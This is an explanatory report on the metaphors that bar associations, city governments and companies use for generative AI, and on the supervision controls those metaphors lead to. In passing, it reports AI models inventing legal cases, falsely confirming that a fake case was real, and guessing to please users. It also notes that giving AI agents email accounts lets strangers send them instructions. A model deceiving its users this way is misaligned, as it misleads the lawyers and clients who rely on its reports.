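### What the stochastic parrots paper argued

Garces ended the 2023 guidelines with a list of further reading, noting that the city did not endorse any of it. One link leads to what he called a "major paper that predicted much of the harms/risks" that people were then experiencing. He did not give its title, and the word "parrot" does not appear in the guidelines.

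*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) appeared almost two years before ChatGPT, when models were growing very fast. BERT, from 2019, had 340 million adjustable weights and learned from 16 gigabytes of text, while Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion weights and learned from 745 gigabytes. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru and co-author Margaret Mitchell worked at Google, which reportedly fired both of them over the paper.

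The stochastic parrot argument starts from the linguistic idea that a language pairs forms, such as sounds or written words, with meanings. A language model's training data contain only forms, so in the authors' view the model has no access to meaning. It learns which forms tend to go together and combines them according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random in a way that follows a probability distribution, and "parrot" refers to repeating words without understanding them.

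When people communicate, they constantly guess what the other person believes and intends, and they do the same with text from a machine. Bender and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3 answered a question about a Russian mercenary group with a detailed biography of its leader. The passage seems coherent, but they argue that the reader supplies the coherence. The danger is that people will read such text as the words of someone accountable for them, when nobody is.

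"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives an example from machine translation of the harm fluent errors can do. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and a translation program turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested him. A clumsy translation might have made the officers suspicious, but the fluent one gave them no reason to look further. Boston guards against this kind of error by requiring a proficient speaker to check translations and, more recently, by requiring permission to translate vital documents. The control became stricter even though the autocorrect passage was removed.

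The recommendations are mostly for developers, who should weigh the environmental and financial costs before they start. The authors cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Developers should also set aside money for documenting their training data, and collect only as much as they can document. Before building anything, a team should hold a "pre-mortem", in which members imagine that the project has failed and work out why. The authors also ask whether developers could watermark generated text so that others can detect it.

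A city government that buys access to a finished model can do little of this. It can't document data it has never seen, though it could demand documentation from a supplier. Garces mentioned that experiments with AI use electricity and cause emissions, but he set no limit on either.

The paper and the guidelines are most alike on accountability. Bender and colleagues worried about text entering conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it", and Boston made an employee accountable for every such text. The paper may have influenced the rule, but Garces used autocorrect as his example, and public servants were accountable for their documents long before either existed.

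### Why officials rarely mention parrots

The metaphor became famous outside official documents. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Bender about the phrase, reports that the stochastic parrot paper had more than 8,000 citations. The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT".

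The parrot metaphor is rare in the official guidance examined here, though a handful of documents can't establish a rate for official guidance as a whole. The word "parrot" doesn't appear in either of Boston's documents or in the National League of Cities' comparison of four cities. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education does seem to contain it, judging by Glion Library's *Controversies around generative AI and their implications for education*, which appears to reproduce part of that guidance. The drafters explain that the models lack an understanding of the real world and attribute the term to others, noting that people "sometimes pejoratively" call the models stochastic parrots.

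Drafters have practical reasons to avoid the phrase "stochastic parrot." An official who wants staff to check their facts can mention autocorrect without starting an argument, but "stochastic parrot" is likely to start one. A writer quoted in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* told Bender that he avoids the phrase because it brings "a hundred AI bros" to tell him that models don't work that way, and other metaphors are available. Bender concedes that most people don't know what "stochastic" means. The phrase would also be strange in a document that, like Boston's, encourages people to use the product.

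In universities, the parrot does appear in arguments against using the technology, most clearly in Bender's own. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports that in her Harvey Mudd College lecture, "Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot", she compared asking a language model a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy. Here the metaphor comes with a much stricter control than Boston's, which is that people should not ask the model questions at all, on the reasoning that a correct answer is only luck.

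Groups of teachers who refuse the technology tend to give different reasons. More than 1,000 people had signed *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025) by the end of November 2025. Its signatories pledge not to rewrite their courses around generative AI, object to forcing educators to comply with technology they find unethical, and defend students' right to refuse it. These commitments don't depend on whether the models understand language.

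Refusing generative AI has become an organized position in universities, and the case for it rests at least as much on academic freedom, labor and ethics as on how a model produces text. The *Manifesto for a Human(e) Future* (2026) asks universities to respect the human labor of creating knowledge. *CCCC Resolution Ignites Debate on AI and Academic Freedom* reports that in March 2026 the largest US organization of college writing teachers affirmed that students and faculty may refuse generative AI. The University of Michigan University Senate's motion *A Call for GenAI-Free Zones* (2026) followed a month later, after faculty demanded a comprehensive policy.

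The metaphor led Bender, its best-known advocate, to advise against one use of the technology but to set conditions for others. In slides for a medical audience, she went from the dangers of stochastic parrots to criteria for appropriate uses in medicine, and then tested sample uses against those criteria. She asked when, "if ever", synthetic text is safe, appropriate and desirable.

### Does predicting words limit what a model can do?

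The usual reply to the parrot metaphor is that "predicting the next word" describes how developers train a model but explains little about what the model must do to predict well. Suppose a model has to predict what follows "4,817 + 2,965 =" in a text. If the sum appears nowhere in its training data, the model can't recall the answer, and the reliable way to predict 7,782 is to add the numbers. Training scores only the prediction, whatever calculation inside the network produces it, and a harder text may require a more elaborate calculation.

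Post-training makes "autocomplete" a less accurate description of language models. Developers also reward correct answers in mathematics and programming, so the word a model rates most probable is no longer simply the one most likely to come next in internet text. Models still produce one token at a time, as they did in 2021, but this doesn't show how well they can reason, just as typing one character at a time doesn't show how well a person can.

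Results in mathematics are strong evidence that text predictors can do more than rearrange the text they were trained on. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which is enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and each solution had to be a full written proof.

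These results also bear on Bender's claim that a correct output is correct "just by chance". She may be right in the sense that the procedure that picks the next word has no separate step that tests whether the sentence is true. But she is wrong if "by chance" means that the output has no connection to the question, as with a Magic 8 Ball. Every step of a long proof has to be right, and a program that strung symbols together at random would practically never write a valid one.

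Some critics object that models can't be parrots because they produce new sentences. In the interview with Bender and colleagues, Bender replies that "stochastic" means the program parrots its data back, but not word for word. She would rather people thought of the verb "to parrot" than of the bird, which surely has an inner life. Others say that humans, too, produce one word after another. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender answers that people always experience form and meaning together, and that such comparisons belittle human beings to make the systems look grander.

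Her argument about meaning is harder to refute with mathematics than it may seem. A program can check a formal proof by form alone, testing whether each line follows from earlier lines under fixed rules, without understanding what a triangle or a number is. The 2021 paper allowed that models could succeed at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". Someone who defends the parrot metaphor can therefore accept that a model's proofs are correct and still deny that the model understood them.

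That defense removes the part of the argument that matters most to an organization. If a model can do olympiad mathematics by manipulating form, a manager can no longer use "it only manipulates form" to decide which tasks to withhold from it. The premise about training data is also weaker now, because the paper dealt with models that learned from text alone, while many current models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers. Bender grants in the interview that a model may contain some real mapping between text and images, though she expects people to overestimate it.

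Her more recent case against the technology relies less on what models can't do. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Bender (2026) urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in teaching and research, and to speak up about exploitative labor and AI's environmental effects. A new proof doesn't weaken these objections or the worry about accountability. The paper's point about fluency has probably grown stronger, because readers have even less reason to doubt a text when most of what the program writes is good.

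### Controls that rest on the old description

A rule based on what models cannot do needs review as the models improve. Boston's 2023 guidelines included the instruction "Do not rely on generative AI to provide accurate answers". As a description of what the models could do, this was fair at the time but is now out of date. It is still sound advice if it means that staff should check answers that matter.

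Rules against using models for analysis are the clearest example. Someone who believes that a model only completes sentences will let it polish a memo but not interpret a budget. The City of Boston no longer takes this view. It now tells residents that AI assistants can analyze documents, images and data, and its employees named data analysis among the uses that interest them most. An organization that still forbids analysis because "it's just autocomplete" is relying on an outdated reason.

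An employer that restricts analysis because it sees models as autocomplete may be able to find a better reason. It could have a model redo some of its past analyses and compare the results with what its employees produced. If the model fell short, the employer could reasonably restrict analysis until a model did well on the same tasks. The autocomplete comparison provides no such test, since even a model that does the work well still generates one token at a time.

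Garces told Boston employees to read the whole document before making a decision, partly because a model's summary might leave something out. Better models reduce that risk, but an official who has to defend a decision to a resident may still need to know the document, just as they would if a colleague had written the summary.

Most of the uses that Boston bans today have little to do with prediction. The city says the worst uses interfere with decisions about residents' access to services, human rights or civil liberties, or hand those decisions over to a program. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes about who qualifies for a benefit, but residents would still face decisions that no official had made. Better software also wouldn't remove the need for consent from a person whose voice it imitates.

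Boston's 2026 policy still uses the old description, defining generative AI as technology that can "learn from and mimic" large amounts of data to create content. Its controls accordingly cover the data that staff put in, the content that comes out and the purposes they use it for. The policy also restricts staff to tools on the city's list, which lets officials reject a dangerous product. These controls would be enough for a program that only writes text, but the policy sets no rule for what an approved tool may do by itself, such as sending an email or changing a file, and this omission may cause harm.

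## The intern: supervising a model as a junior assistant

In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a radio host asked Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, how to use the program. Mollick told him to imagine chatting with an "omniscient, eager-to-please intern who sometimes lies to you" and said that anyone who did so would be "in great shape", according to NPR's *Has AI reached the point where a software program can do better* (2022).

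"Lies" is too strong, because a liar knows the truth. "Eager-to-please" is closer, since developers reward models for guessing rather than leaving an answer blank, as Kalai and colleagues showed. "Omniscient" is an odd word for an intern, who usually knows less than the people they work for. But unlike the autocorrect metaphor, the description gave beginners a familiar working relationship, in which one party assigns work and corrects the other's drafts.

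Lawyers noticed the line quickly. It appeared before the end of the month in a law school blog post, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *ChatGPT Chatbot Can Write Anything from Student Essays to Legal Briefs* (2022). In April 2024 the D.C. Bar quoted it to explain why ChatGPT had invented the cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. The Bar took it from a second NPR story, which also ran as WHYY's *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you*.

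Mollick used the comparison outside law as well. Business Insider's *A Wharton professor says AI is like an 'intern'* (2023) quotes him telling business readers that this intern "lies a little bit" to make its bosses happy. By then he had also required his own students to check the program's results against other sources, answer for its errors and omissions, and acknowledge when and how they had used it (Michigan Public, 2023). Anyone who has managed an intern would recognize the first two requirements, but managers don't usually credit the intern who drafted their memo. Mollick based the disclosure requirement on his university's academic honesty policies.

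### The duty to supervise nonlawyers

Law firms had rules for junior help long before ChatGPT. Each US state sets its own rules of professional conduct, and most follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Model Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers who help with legal work, such as paralegals, investigators and outside contractors. A firm's partners must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give "reasonable assurance" that these people act compatibly with a lawyer's duties. A lawyer who directly supervises one of them must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person does so. Because the standard is reasonable effort, a paralegal's mistake doesn't by itself mean that the lawyer broke the rule.

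In 2012 the ABA changed the word "assistants" in the rule to "assistance". *Synthetic Thought* (Lawrence, 2025, *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*) explains that the ABA wanted to cover every nonlawyer who helps a lawyer and wasn't thinking of AI, but that the new word makes it easier to apply the rule to software. The body of the rule still refers to a "person", so a bar that wants lawyers to supervise a language model has to explain how the rule applies.

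The D.C. Bar quoted Mollick on the intern but avoided the problem by not treating the program as one. Its section on nonlawyer assistants is about the people who use AI. The Bar says partners should have them verify the AI's output and make sure that a product protects client information before they use it. A firm could also vet one product and require everyone to use it. The Bar uses the intern comparison to explain hallucination, but none of these controls depends on the comparison, so the opinion is grade 1 evidence at most.

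The ABA took a similar approach in Formal Opinion 512, its national guidance on generative AI, in July 2024. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on how their firm may use the tools, and supervisors must make sure that lawyers and staff get training and follow the rules. The ABA also applied its older advice on outside contractors to the companies that supply AI. The same opinion describes programs that generate text as prediction tools that produce a statistically probable output, and people don't usually supervise tools of that kind. The duties don't depend on this description, because they mainly require lawyers to supervise people and suppliers, and they would be the same however the software worked.

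Florida is the clearest case of a bar that applied the assistant's rules to the program itself. In the Florida Bar's *Ethics Opinion 24-1* (2024), which is advisory, the drafters admitted that their state's rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as "a person". They nevertheless found many of its standards useful for generative AI, because lawyers who rely on it run many of the same risks as lawyers who rely on "inexperienced or overconfident nonlawyer assistants". Four controls follow in the opinion:

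- A firm must have policies that reasonably assure that its use of generative AI is compatible with its lawyers' duties, as it must for staff.
- A lawyer must review the program's work in situations where they would have to review a paralegal's, and must verify all of its research.
- A lawyer may not delegate to the program anything that amounts to practicing law, such as negotiating a claim, or that requires a lawyer's personal judgment.
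- A chatbot that talks to prospective clients should follow the limits on nonlawyers who conduct first interviews. They must make clear that they are not lawyers, ask only for facts and give no legal advice.

This is grade 2 evidence. The last two controls address the risks that the program might negotiate a claim or accidentally take on a client. A lawyer who thought of it as a search engine or as autocorrect would have no reason to consider either risk. The assistant comparison led the Florida Bar to both, and to an older opinion that already dealt with one of them. The comparison was not strictly necessary even here, since the Florida Bar separately used its advertising rules to require firms to tell prospective clients that they are talking to an AI program.

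Unlike a rule based on what models can't do, the ban on delegating legal judgment would still apply to a better model, because Florida denies that work to paralegals however skilled they are. The Florida Supreme Court has since amended the state's rules, and *AI in the Scales of Justice* lists the rule on nonlawyer assistants among the key changes.

### North Carolina's two comparisons

The North Carolina State Bar's *2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* (2024) places AI "somewhere between" the programs that lawyers already use, such as research databases and case management software, and nonlawyer staff, including paralegals and summer associates (law students working at a firm for a summer).

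The position on the spectrum matters most when the State Bar considers whether lawyers must tell clients that they use AI. A lawyer generally doesn't have to mention it for ordinary tasks such as legal research or generic case management. But delegating "substantive tasks" to AI is similar to outsourcing legal work to a nonlawyer or other outside service, and the lawyer must first get the client's informed consent.

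Suppose Dana Reid, who owns a bakery in Durham, pays $60,000 for an oven that fails in its second month, and the seller refuses to refund her. Reid hires a lawyer whose firm has approved a secure AI product for client work. The lawyer first uses it to find North Carolina decisions on warranties and to sort 800 emails between Reid and the seller by date. The lawyer generally doesn't need to tell Reid about either use, but must read the decisions before relying on them.

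The seller then offers $35,000 to settle. The lawyer plans to give the product the contract, the emails and the decisions, and ask it to choose Reid's legal claims, judge the offer and write the reply. She expects to adopt most of what it produces. Because this would delegate substantive work, she must first explain the plan to Reid and get her agreement. If Reid refuses, the lawyer has to do the analysis another way.

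| Step in Reid's case | What the State Bar compares it to | What Reid must be able to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding decisions on warranties | Ordinary use of a tool | Nothing, in general |
| Sorting emails by date | Ordinary use of a tool | Nothing, in general |
| Choosing claims and judging the offer | Outsourcing to a nonlawyer or outside service | Whether the lawyer may delegate the work to AI |

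The State Bar doesn't define "substantive", but explains that what counts depends on the technology, the intended product and how heavily the lawyer relies on the result. Reid's lawyer might ask a research question and get back a memo that recommends dropping one claim. If she simply adopts the recommendation, she has delegated a judgment even though she only meant to do research. This will happen more often as research products generate more of the analysis.

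The risk of hallucination also doesn't separate the two branches, since legal research needs no notice even though it produced the fake citations in *Mata*. The consent rule seems to protect the client's say over who does the thinking on her case. The Florida Bar cites an older opinion on overseas paralegals that makes this explicit by basing the need for consent partly on whether the client would expect the lawyer to handle the matter personally.

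An intern would be a poor basis for this consent rule, because a firm doesn't ordinarily ask a client's permission before its own intern drafts a letter. The State Bar instead compared AI to outsourced help, for which its 2007 opinion already required advance consent. The comparison determined which existing rule applied. That choice of comparison depended on the task, because Reid's lawyer used the same program as a tool for one job and as a contractor for the next.

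The State Bar's document makes the duty to get consent depend on the comparison, but it requires lawyers to review the output under either one. It holds them responsible for reviewing the results of a research program, a keyword search of emails, accounts prepared by a longtime assistant and a risk analysis produced by AI.

On fees, the State Bar treats AI much more like software. In its example, a lawyer who charges $300 an hour used to spend three hours on a set of standard estate planning documents. With AI, the work takes her one hour, so she may bill $300 for her time, not $900. If the client agrees, she may also pass on the cost of the AI as an expense, like copies and postage. Many firms bill clients by the hour for a paralegal's work, but under this opinion they may not bill that way for work done by AI.

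### Ayinde and the unsupervised trainee

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), England's High Court held that a lawyer who relies on AI research must check it against authoritative sources. The judges likened this duty to checking an internet search and to answering for the work of a trainee solicitor or pupil barrister (a barrister in the final stage of training). They made both comparisons in the same sentence, so they evidently didn't think the duty to check depended on whether AI is more like a junior lawyer or an internet search.

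The facts of the case make the comparison with a pupil less reassuring. Frederick Ayinde had sued the London borough of Haringey over temporary housing. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was herself a pupil at the time, cited five cases that did not exist. She told the court that she had received no supervision in the second half of her pupillage and that nobody had checked her written work. Her chambers, the group of barristers she worked in, disputed that her supervision was inadequate.

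Forey denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realizing what they were. The judges thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because the people who trained and supervised her might also have failed, and partly because she was so junior. They referred her to her regulator and asked it to look into her supervision as well.

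The solicitors who hired Forey hadn't checked her work either. Haringey Law Centre, a charity with little money and many cases, relied on specialist barristers and did not normally verify their citations. When the borough's solicitor said he couldn't find the five cases, Victor Amadigwe, who ran the law centre, asked Forey for copies, which she never sent. She drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and Amadigwe approved it after changing "me" and "I" to "we". He has since told his colleagues to check every citation a barrister gives them.

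In a second case that the court heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his own client had done with AI tools. The client was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. Of the 45 citations in the papers, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of the invented decisions bore the name of the judge dealing with the case.

The judges concluded that more guidance would not be enough. Regulators, the barristers' professional body and the judiciary had all published warnings by January 2024. The court therefore called for "practical and effective measures" from heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators, who must ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and meets their duties when using AI. In future cases of this kind, the court will ask whether those leaders have done this.

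The judges' demand on leaders goes further than telling individual lawyers to check their work. It resembles how the profession already handles pupils, whose supervisors must have training, provide a suitable program, document each pupil's progress, and not sign off a pupil who falls short of the required standards. But the judges did not draw this comparison. They justified the demand by the harm that misuse of AI does to the justice system, and they asked leaders to train the people who use AI, not to document the software's progress.

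### How far a model resembles an intern

An intern who cites a case can explain where they found it, and the supervisor can learn something from a hesitant answer. A model's account of its own work is less useful. Schwartz, for example, got false confirmation from ChatGPT that *Varghese* was real. A British tax tribunal had suggested prompts that might help, such as telling the program not to answer if it was unsure and asking it for the weaknesses of a case. The High Court disagreed that these would materially reduce the risk. Its "critical safeguard" was to check the output against an authoritative source. Questioning a model does help when it returns a link or document that the supervisor can open and check.

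If a supervisor explains to an intern why a citation is wrong, the intern will probably remember, but a correction typed into a chat does not normally change the model's weights. The firm can add the correction to the product's stored memory or standing instructions, but the model may not apply it reliably, and the supplier may replace the model next month. But a firm can give the same written instructions to every copy of a model at once, whereas it has to train new interns every summer.

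Discipline doesn't carry over from interns to models. Interns want a good reference and perhaps a job, so they have reasons to be careful when nobody is watching. A firm can threaten to stop paying for the product, but that doesn't make the model more careful with the next citation. Any deterrent has to work on the staff who use the product or the company that sells it.

A supervisor also gets less warning from a model's writing than from an intern's. An intern who doesn't understand a question often produces a thin or muddled draft, so the supervisor knows where to look. Lawrence demonstrates how little a reader can learn from a model's prose. The first paragraph of his conclusion smoothly summarizes the ethics of AI in law, and in its last sentence he discloses that ChatGPT wrote the rest of the paragraph.

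The difference in speed causes the most practical trouble. An intern might summarize ten contracts in a day, and a lawyer can check them that evening. If a model summarizes 400 contracts in an hour and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to compare each summary with its contract, a full check takes 100 hours. The D.C. Bar warned that the time spent verifying AI output may outweigh the benefit of using AI, and quoted a management professor who had observed that producing text now takes less work while verifying it takes "significantly" more.

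Lawrence goes further and doubts that supervision is possible at all. He argues that lawyers can't see how a model reaches its answers, so supervising one is at most like spinning a roulette wheel and fact-checking the result. The comparison is a bad one, because a roulette wheel's results have nothing to do with the question, whereas a good model's answers are usually relevant and often right. His argument would also rule out supervising interns, since nobody can see inside their heads either. Supervisors manage interns by giving clear assignments, reading the results and noticing which kinds of work go wrong, and they can do the same with a model.

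His practical advice is better than the argument behind it. He wants the ABA to worry less about whether lawyers understand how the programs work and more about whether they know when to use them. A lawyer who knows that a model does badly on decisions from minor courts can act on that without knowing anything about neural networks.

### Lighter review for a model with a good record

Supervisors check a new intern's work closely and relax as the intern proves reliable. The ABA allowed for something similar in Opinion 512. A lawyer may need to check less when using a tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, particularly if earlier experience provides "a reasonable basis for relying on its results". In the ABA's example, a lawyer who wants AI to summarize many long contracts may not need to review every contract by hand if they test the tool on a smaller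 set and find its summaries accurate.

The National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes both pieces of advice. Mississippi's bar had copied the passage about earlier experience word for word and added the slogan "trust but verify". The critic imagines a lawyer who has used a legal research product for some time without seeing it invent a case, so checks less and may be the next to file a fake citation. Suppliers keep changing their products, so last week's experience may not apply today. The ABA's own opinion called the technology "a rapidly moving target" and cited research by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in specialist legal products.

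The objection to the ABA's contract example is that it leaves out how much was at stake, whether the test contracts resembled the others, and what would happen if the lawyer missed a clause. The supplier might also change the model between the test and the real job.

The best reply is that lawyers already accept incomplete checking when there are too many documents to read. The D.C. Bar notes that AI has become an accepted part of document review because experience showed that some products, properly used, give accurate results at lower cost. People who read thousands of contracts get tired and miss things too. If a lawyer had to reread every contract, the AI would save almost nothing, and some clients couldn't afford the review. The critic partly agrees, accepting tests on a smaller set for a limited first pass if the tests are recent and use the same product on the same kind of documents.

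How much a test justifies also depends on its size. Suppose a lawyer checks 50 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be almost 6%, because even at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no errors about one time in 20 (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). Among 1,000 contracts, that would mean up to 58 faulty summaries. Lowering the highest plausible error rate to 1% would take about 300 summaries with no errors. The smaller test may be enough for a client who wants a rough picture of its leases, but probably not for one about to buy a company for $200 million, since a single missed clause could cost more than the whole review.

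The critic is right about citations. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for every case in it, and one invented case can bring a penalty even if the rest are real. Confirming that a case exists takes a minute or two, so skipping the check saves little time. Sampling suits large jobs where the client can tolerate a few errors, not court filings.

The intern comparison makes it easier to mistakenly trust a model because of work that an earlier model did. An intern who did careful work in May is still the same person in June, so a supervisor can reasonably build up trust. But a supplier may replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name and appearance. A firm that relaxes its review because of a good record should therefore test the product again whenever the supplier changes it, and on a fixed schedule in case the supplier doesn't announce a change.

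### Supervising a model that does the task better

Supervising an intern assumes the supervisor could do the work better. Mollick's word "omniscient" already hinted at a problem with this assumption in 2022, and on some tasks models now outperform many of the professionals who check them. A less accurate reviewer can then make the result worse. Suppose a set of contracts contains 100 risky clauses, and the model finds 95 while the lawyer finds 85. If the lawyer overrules the model whenever they disagree, the client gets only the 85 clauses the lawyer found.

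The lawyer can still help by rereading the contract wherever the lawyer and the model disagree. If the 85 clauses the lawyer found include three of the five the model missed, the two together find 98. This works only if the lawyer reads at least a sample of the contracts before seeing the model's list, because people who have seen a confident answer tend to go along with it.

Lawyers already supervise people who know more than they do. Haringey Law Centre hired barristers because they were specialists. Amadigwe could have discovered that Forey's cases were missing by searching for them, as the borough's solicitor did, and the search didn't require Forey's training. Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. A lawyer who couldn't have found the best decision on oven warranties can still confirm that it exists, that a higher court hasn't overturned it and that it contains the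 quoted words.

Advice on strategy is harder to check. If a model recommends rejecting the seller's $35,000 offer, Dana Reid's lawyer can't look up in a database whether that's right. For new products, the D.C. Bar suggests that lawyers give the program a task that they or a respected colleague have already done, and compare the results. A firm could do this with 30 old disputes whose outcomes it knows, after making sure that the model can't find those outcomes online. The test would show whether the model's recommendations are generally good, but not whether its advice in Reid's case is right.

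Some of the supervisor's work doesn't require being better than the model at the analysis. Reid may prefer $35,000 now to a year of litigation, even if the model correctly predicts that she would win more in court. Her lawyer has to find out what she wants, make sure the model had the right facts, and explain the choice to her. The North Carolina State Bar would hold the lawyer responsible for the advice even if the model was better at giving it.

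## The employee: AI agents on the organizational chart

Some companies now compare their AI agents to permanent staff rather than to interns, who draft work that somebody else finishes. An AI employee is an AI agent that an organization gives a name, a role or a place on its organizational chart.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented mid-sized firm whose finance department includes an agent called Heath Ledger, with a job title, a shared inbox and monthly performance reviews. When an invoice arrives, Heath Ledger finds the amount and due date, matches the invoice to a purchase order, and writes a short memo about any discrepancy. It can request a missing document or schedule an invoice for the next payment run without approval, but only a human manager can release the money.

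That last rule protects the firm equally well whether or not the agent has a name. The name and title could still change how carefully the manager reads the memo before approving the payment.

### BNY's digital employees

Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) is one of the best-documented cases. By mid-2025 it had dozens of "digital employees", according to Bousquette's *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking*. Fast Company (2025) described two kinds, one for writing code and one for validating payment instructions. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) put the number above 100 in October, and Microsoft, one of the bank's suppliers, has since reported nearly 140.

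Several of BNY's controls resemble the ones a bank would use for a new hire. Each agent has its own login to the programs it needs. Each works in one narrow team, which keeps it from seeing too much information, as Finextra explains. A human supervisor assigns its tasks and reviews its output. A manager must approve a coding agent's fix for a security hole before it goes in. The agents also have avatars and employee numbers in the corporate directory. These don't limit the agents by themselves, though a number could help an investigator trace an action to one agent.

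This is grade 1 evidence. BNY calls the agents employees and controls them somewhat like employees, but Fast Company gives security as the reason for dividing up the data. Bousquette notes that other banks may call the same thing an "AI agent", and a bank that did so would still want to keep its payment software from accessing its personnel files.

The comparison may even have loosened one control. In mid-2025 BNY planned to give the agents email accounts so that they could contact a manager about a problem, and by October the agents had them. Giving a colleague an email account seems normal, but it also lets other people send the agent instructions. A bank that does this needs a rule about whose messages the agent may act on. Few job descriptions contain such a rule, because people can usually tell their manager from a stranger.

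BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, has said that each agent will report to a human manager who reviews its performance, according to Business Chief's *BNY CEO*. Matthew Kropp, who co-wrote *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, told Fortune (2026) that "There's no performance reviews for AI", since it is only software and nobody can hire or fire it. BNY's reviews contradict that claim, but he is right that discipline works no better on an agent than on a model treated as an intern. Reviewing an agent amounts to testing software, and it helps only if a person then narrows the agent's permissions, changes its instructions or replaces it.

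In 2024 Lattice, which sells software for managing staff, announced that it would give AI agents employee records like those of human workers, then withdrew the plan. A year later, BNY's agents nonetheless had managers and logins, and they now have employee numbers too. A company can evidently supervise an agent and limit its access without Lattice's software, so the withdrawal affected how Lattice's customers could describe agents more than how they could control them.

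The description can be a problem in itself. BNY says that AI will not affect its headcount, a question that a company invites when it calls software an employee. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that putting AI on the chart was a good way to make people feel easy to replace, as Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*

### How many managers work with AI employees

Emma Wiles, a professor at Boston University, worked with Megan Hsu, Julie Bedard and Kropp of the BCG Henderson Institute, the think tank of the consultancy BCG, to survey 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organizational or work chart.

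These figures are not estimates for companies in general, because the team recruited managers through a network of paid experts, and about a third of the managers worked in technology or financial services, where agents on charts are more common. A "work chart" may show only which tasks an agent does, so a manager could answer yes even if no agent had a box next to the human staff.

Many companies use more than one metaphor. Among managers with agents on an organizational chart, 51% said their leaders present AI as a teammate and 76% said they present it as a tool, so at least a quarter reported both. An employer may say "teammate" in a speech about the future and "tool" in the product instructions.

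More executives see AI agents as coworkers than put them on official organizational charts. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG in which 76% of executives said they saw agentic AI more as a coworker. An executive can hold this view without giving an agent a title or a manager.

In interviews, the employee comparison affected how people talked about blame. One manager's company has an agent named Kevin, and when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. Another manager said nobody would dock the AI's bonus, but an error is "not on you as a human". If everyone at a company talked this way, nobody would be held responsible for an agent's errors.

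### The ALEX-3 experiment

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment that Bedard et al. had registered in advance. The team analyzed the 813 who passed a simple attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Those in human resources got job descriptions, and those in finance got budgets.

The documents were identical for everyone in the same field, but the team randomly gave the managers one of three accounts of who had drafted them:

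- **AI tool.** The manager had used a generative AI tool to write the drafts.
- **AI employee.** ALEX-3, an AI system that reports to the manager and appears on the department's chart, had written them.
- **Human employee.** Alex, a person who reports to the manager and appears on the chart, had written them.

The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really contain errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the manager flagged. The formula is:

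F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of the 100 passages in the documents contain errors, and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly. Her precision is 0.70, her recall is 0.35, and her F1 score is 0.47. Another manager flags all 100 passages. He catches every error, but his precision is only 0.20, so his F1 score is 0.33. The formula gives credit for finding errors but not for flagging everything.

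On average, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. For review quality, the standard error is small enough to make an average fall of more than about 0.04 in the F1 score unlikely.

The larger differences appeared among managers who had said in the survey that their company already listed agents on a chart:

| Outcome | All managers, "AI tool" | Average change with "AI employee" | Managers with agents on a chart, "AI tool" | Their change with "AI employee" |
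|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | Less than 0.01 lower | 0.44 | 0.07 lower |
| Requests for further review, at a possible cost | 46% | About 2 points higher | 50% | 22 points higher |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 59% | About 2 points lower | 51% | 9 points lower |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 14% | 3 points higher | 19% | 8 points higher |

A fall of 7 points is about the effect of missing one more error out of 20 and raising one more false alarm. For example, if only six of the ten passages the manager flagged had been errors, her score would have dropped from 0.47 to 0.40.

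The result on further review is less clearly bad than it looks. Nearly everyone asked for a second review when asking carried no penalty, so the team added a reward and a penalty. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Among managers with agents on a chart, 50% asked when they thought a tool had written the drafts, and about 72% when they thought ALEX-3 had.

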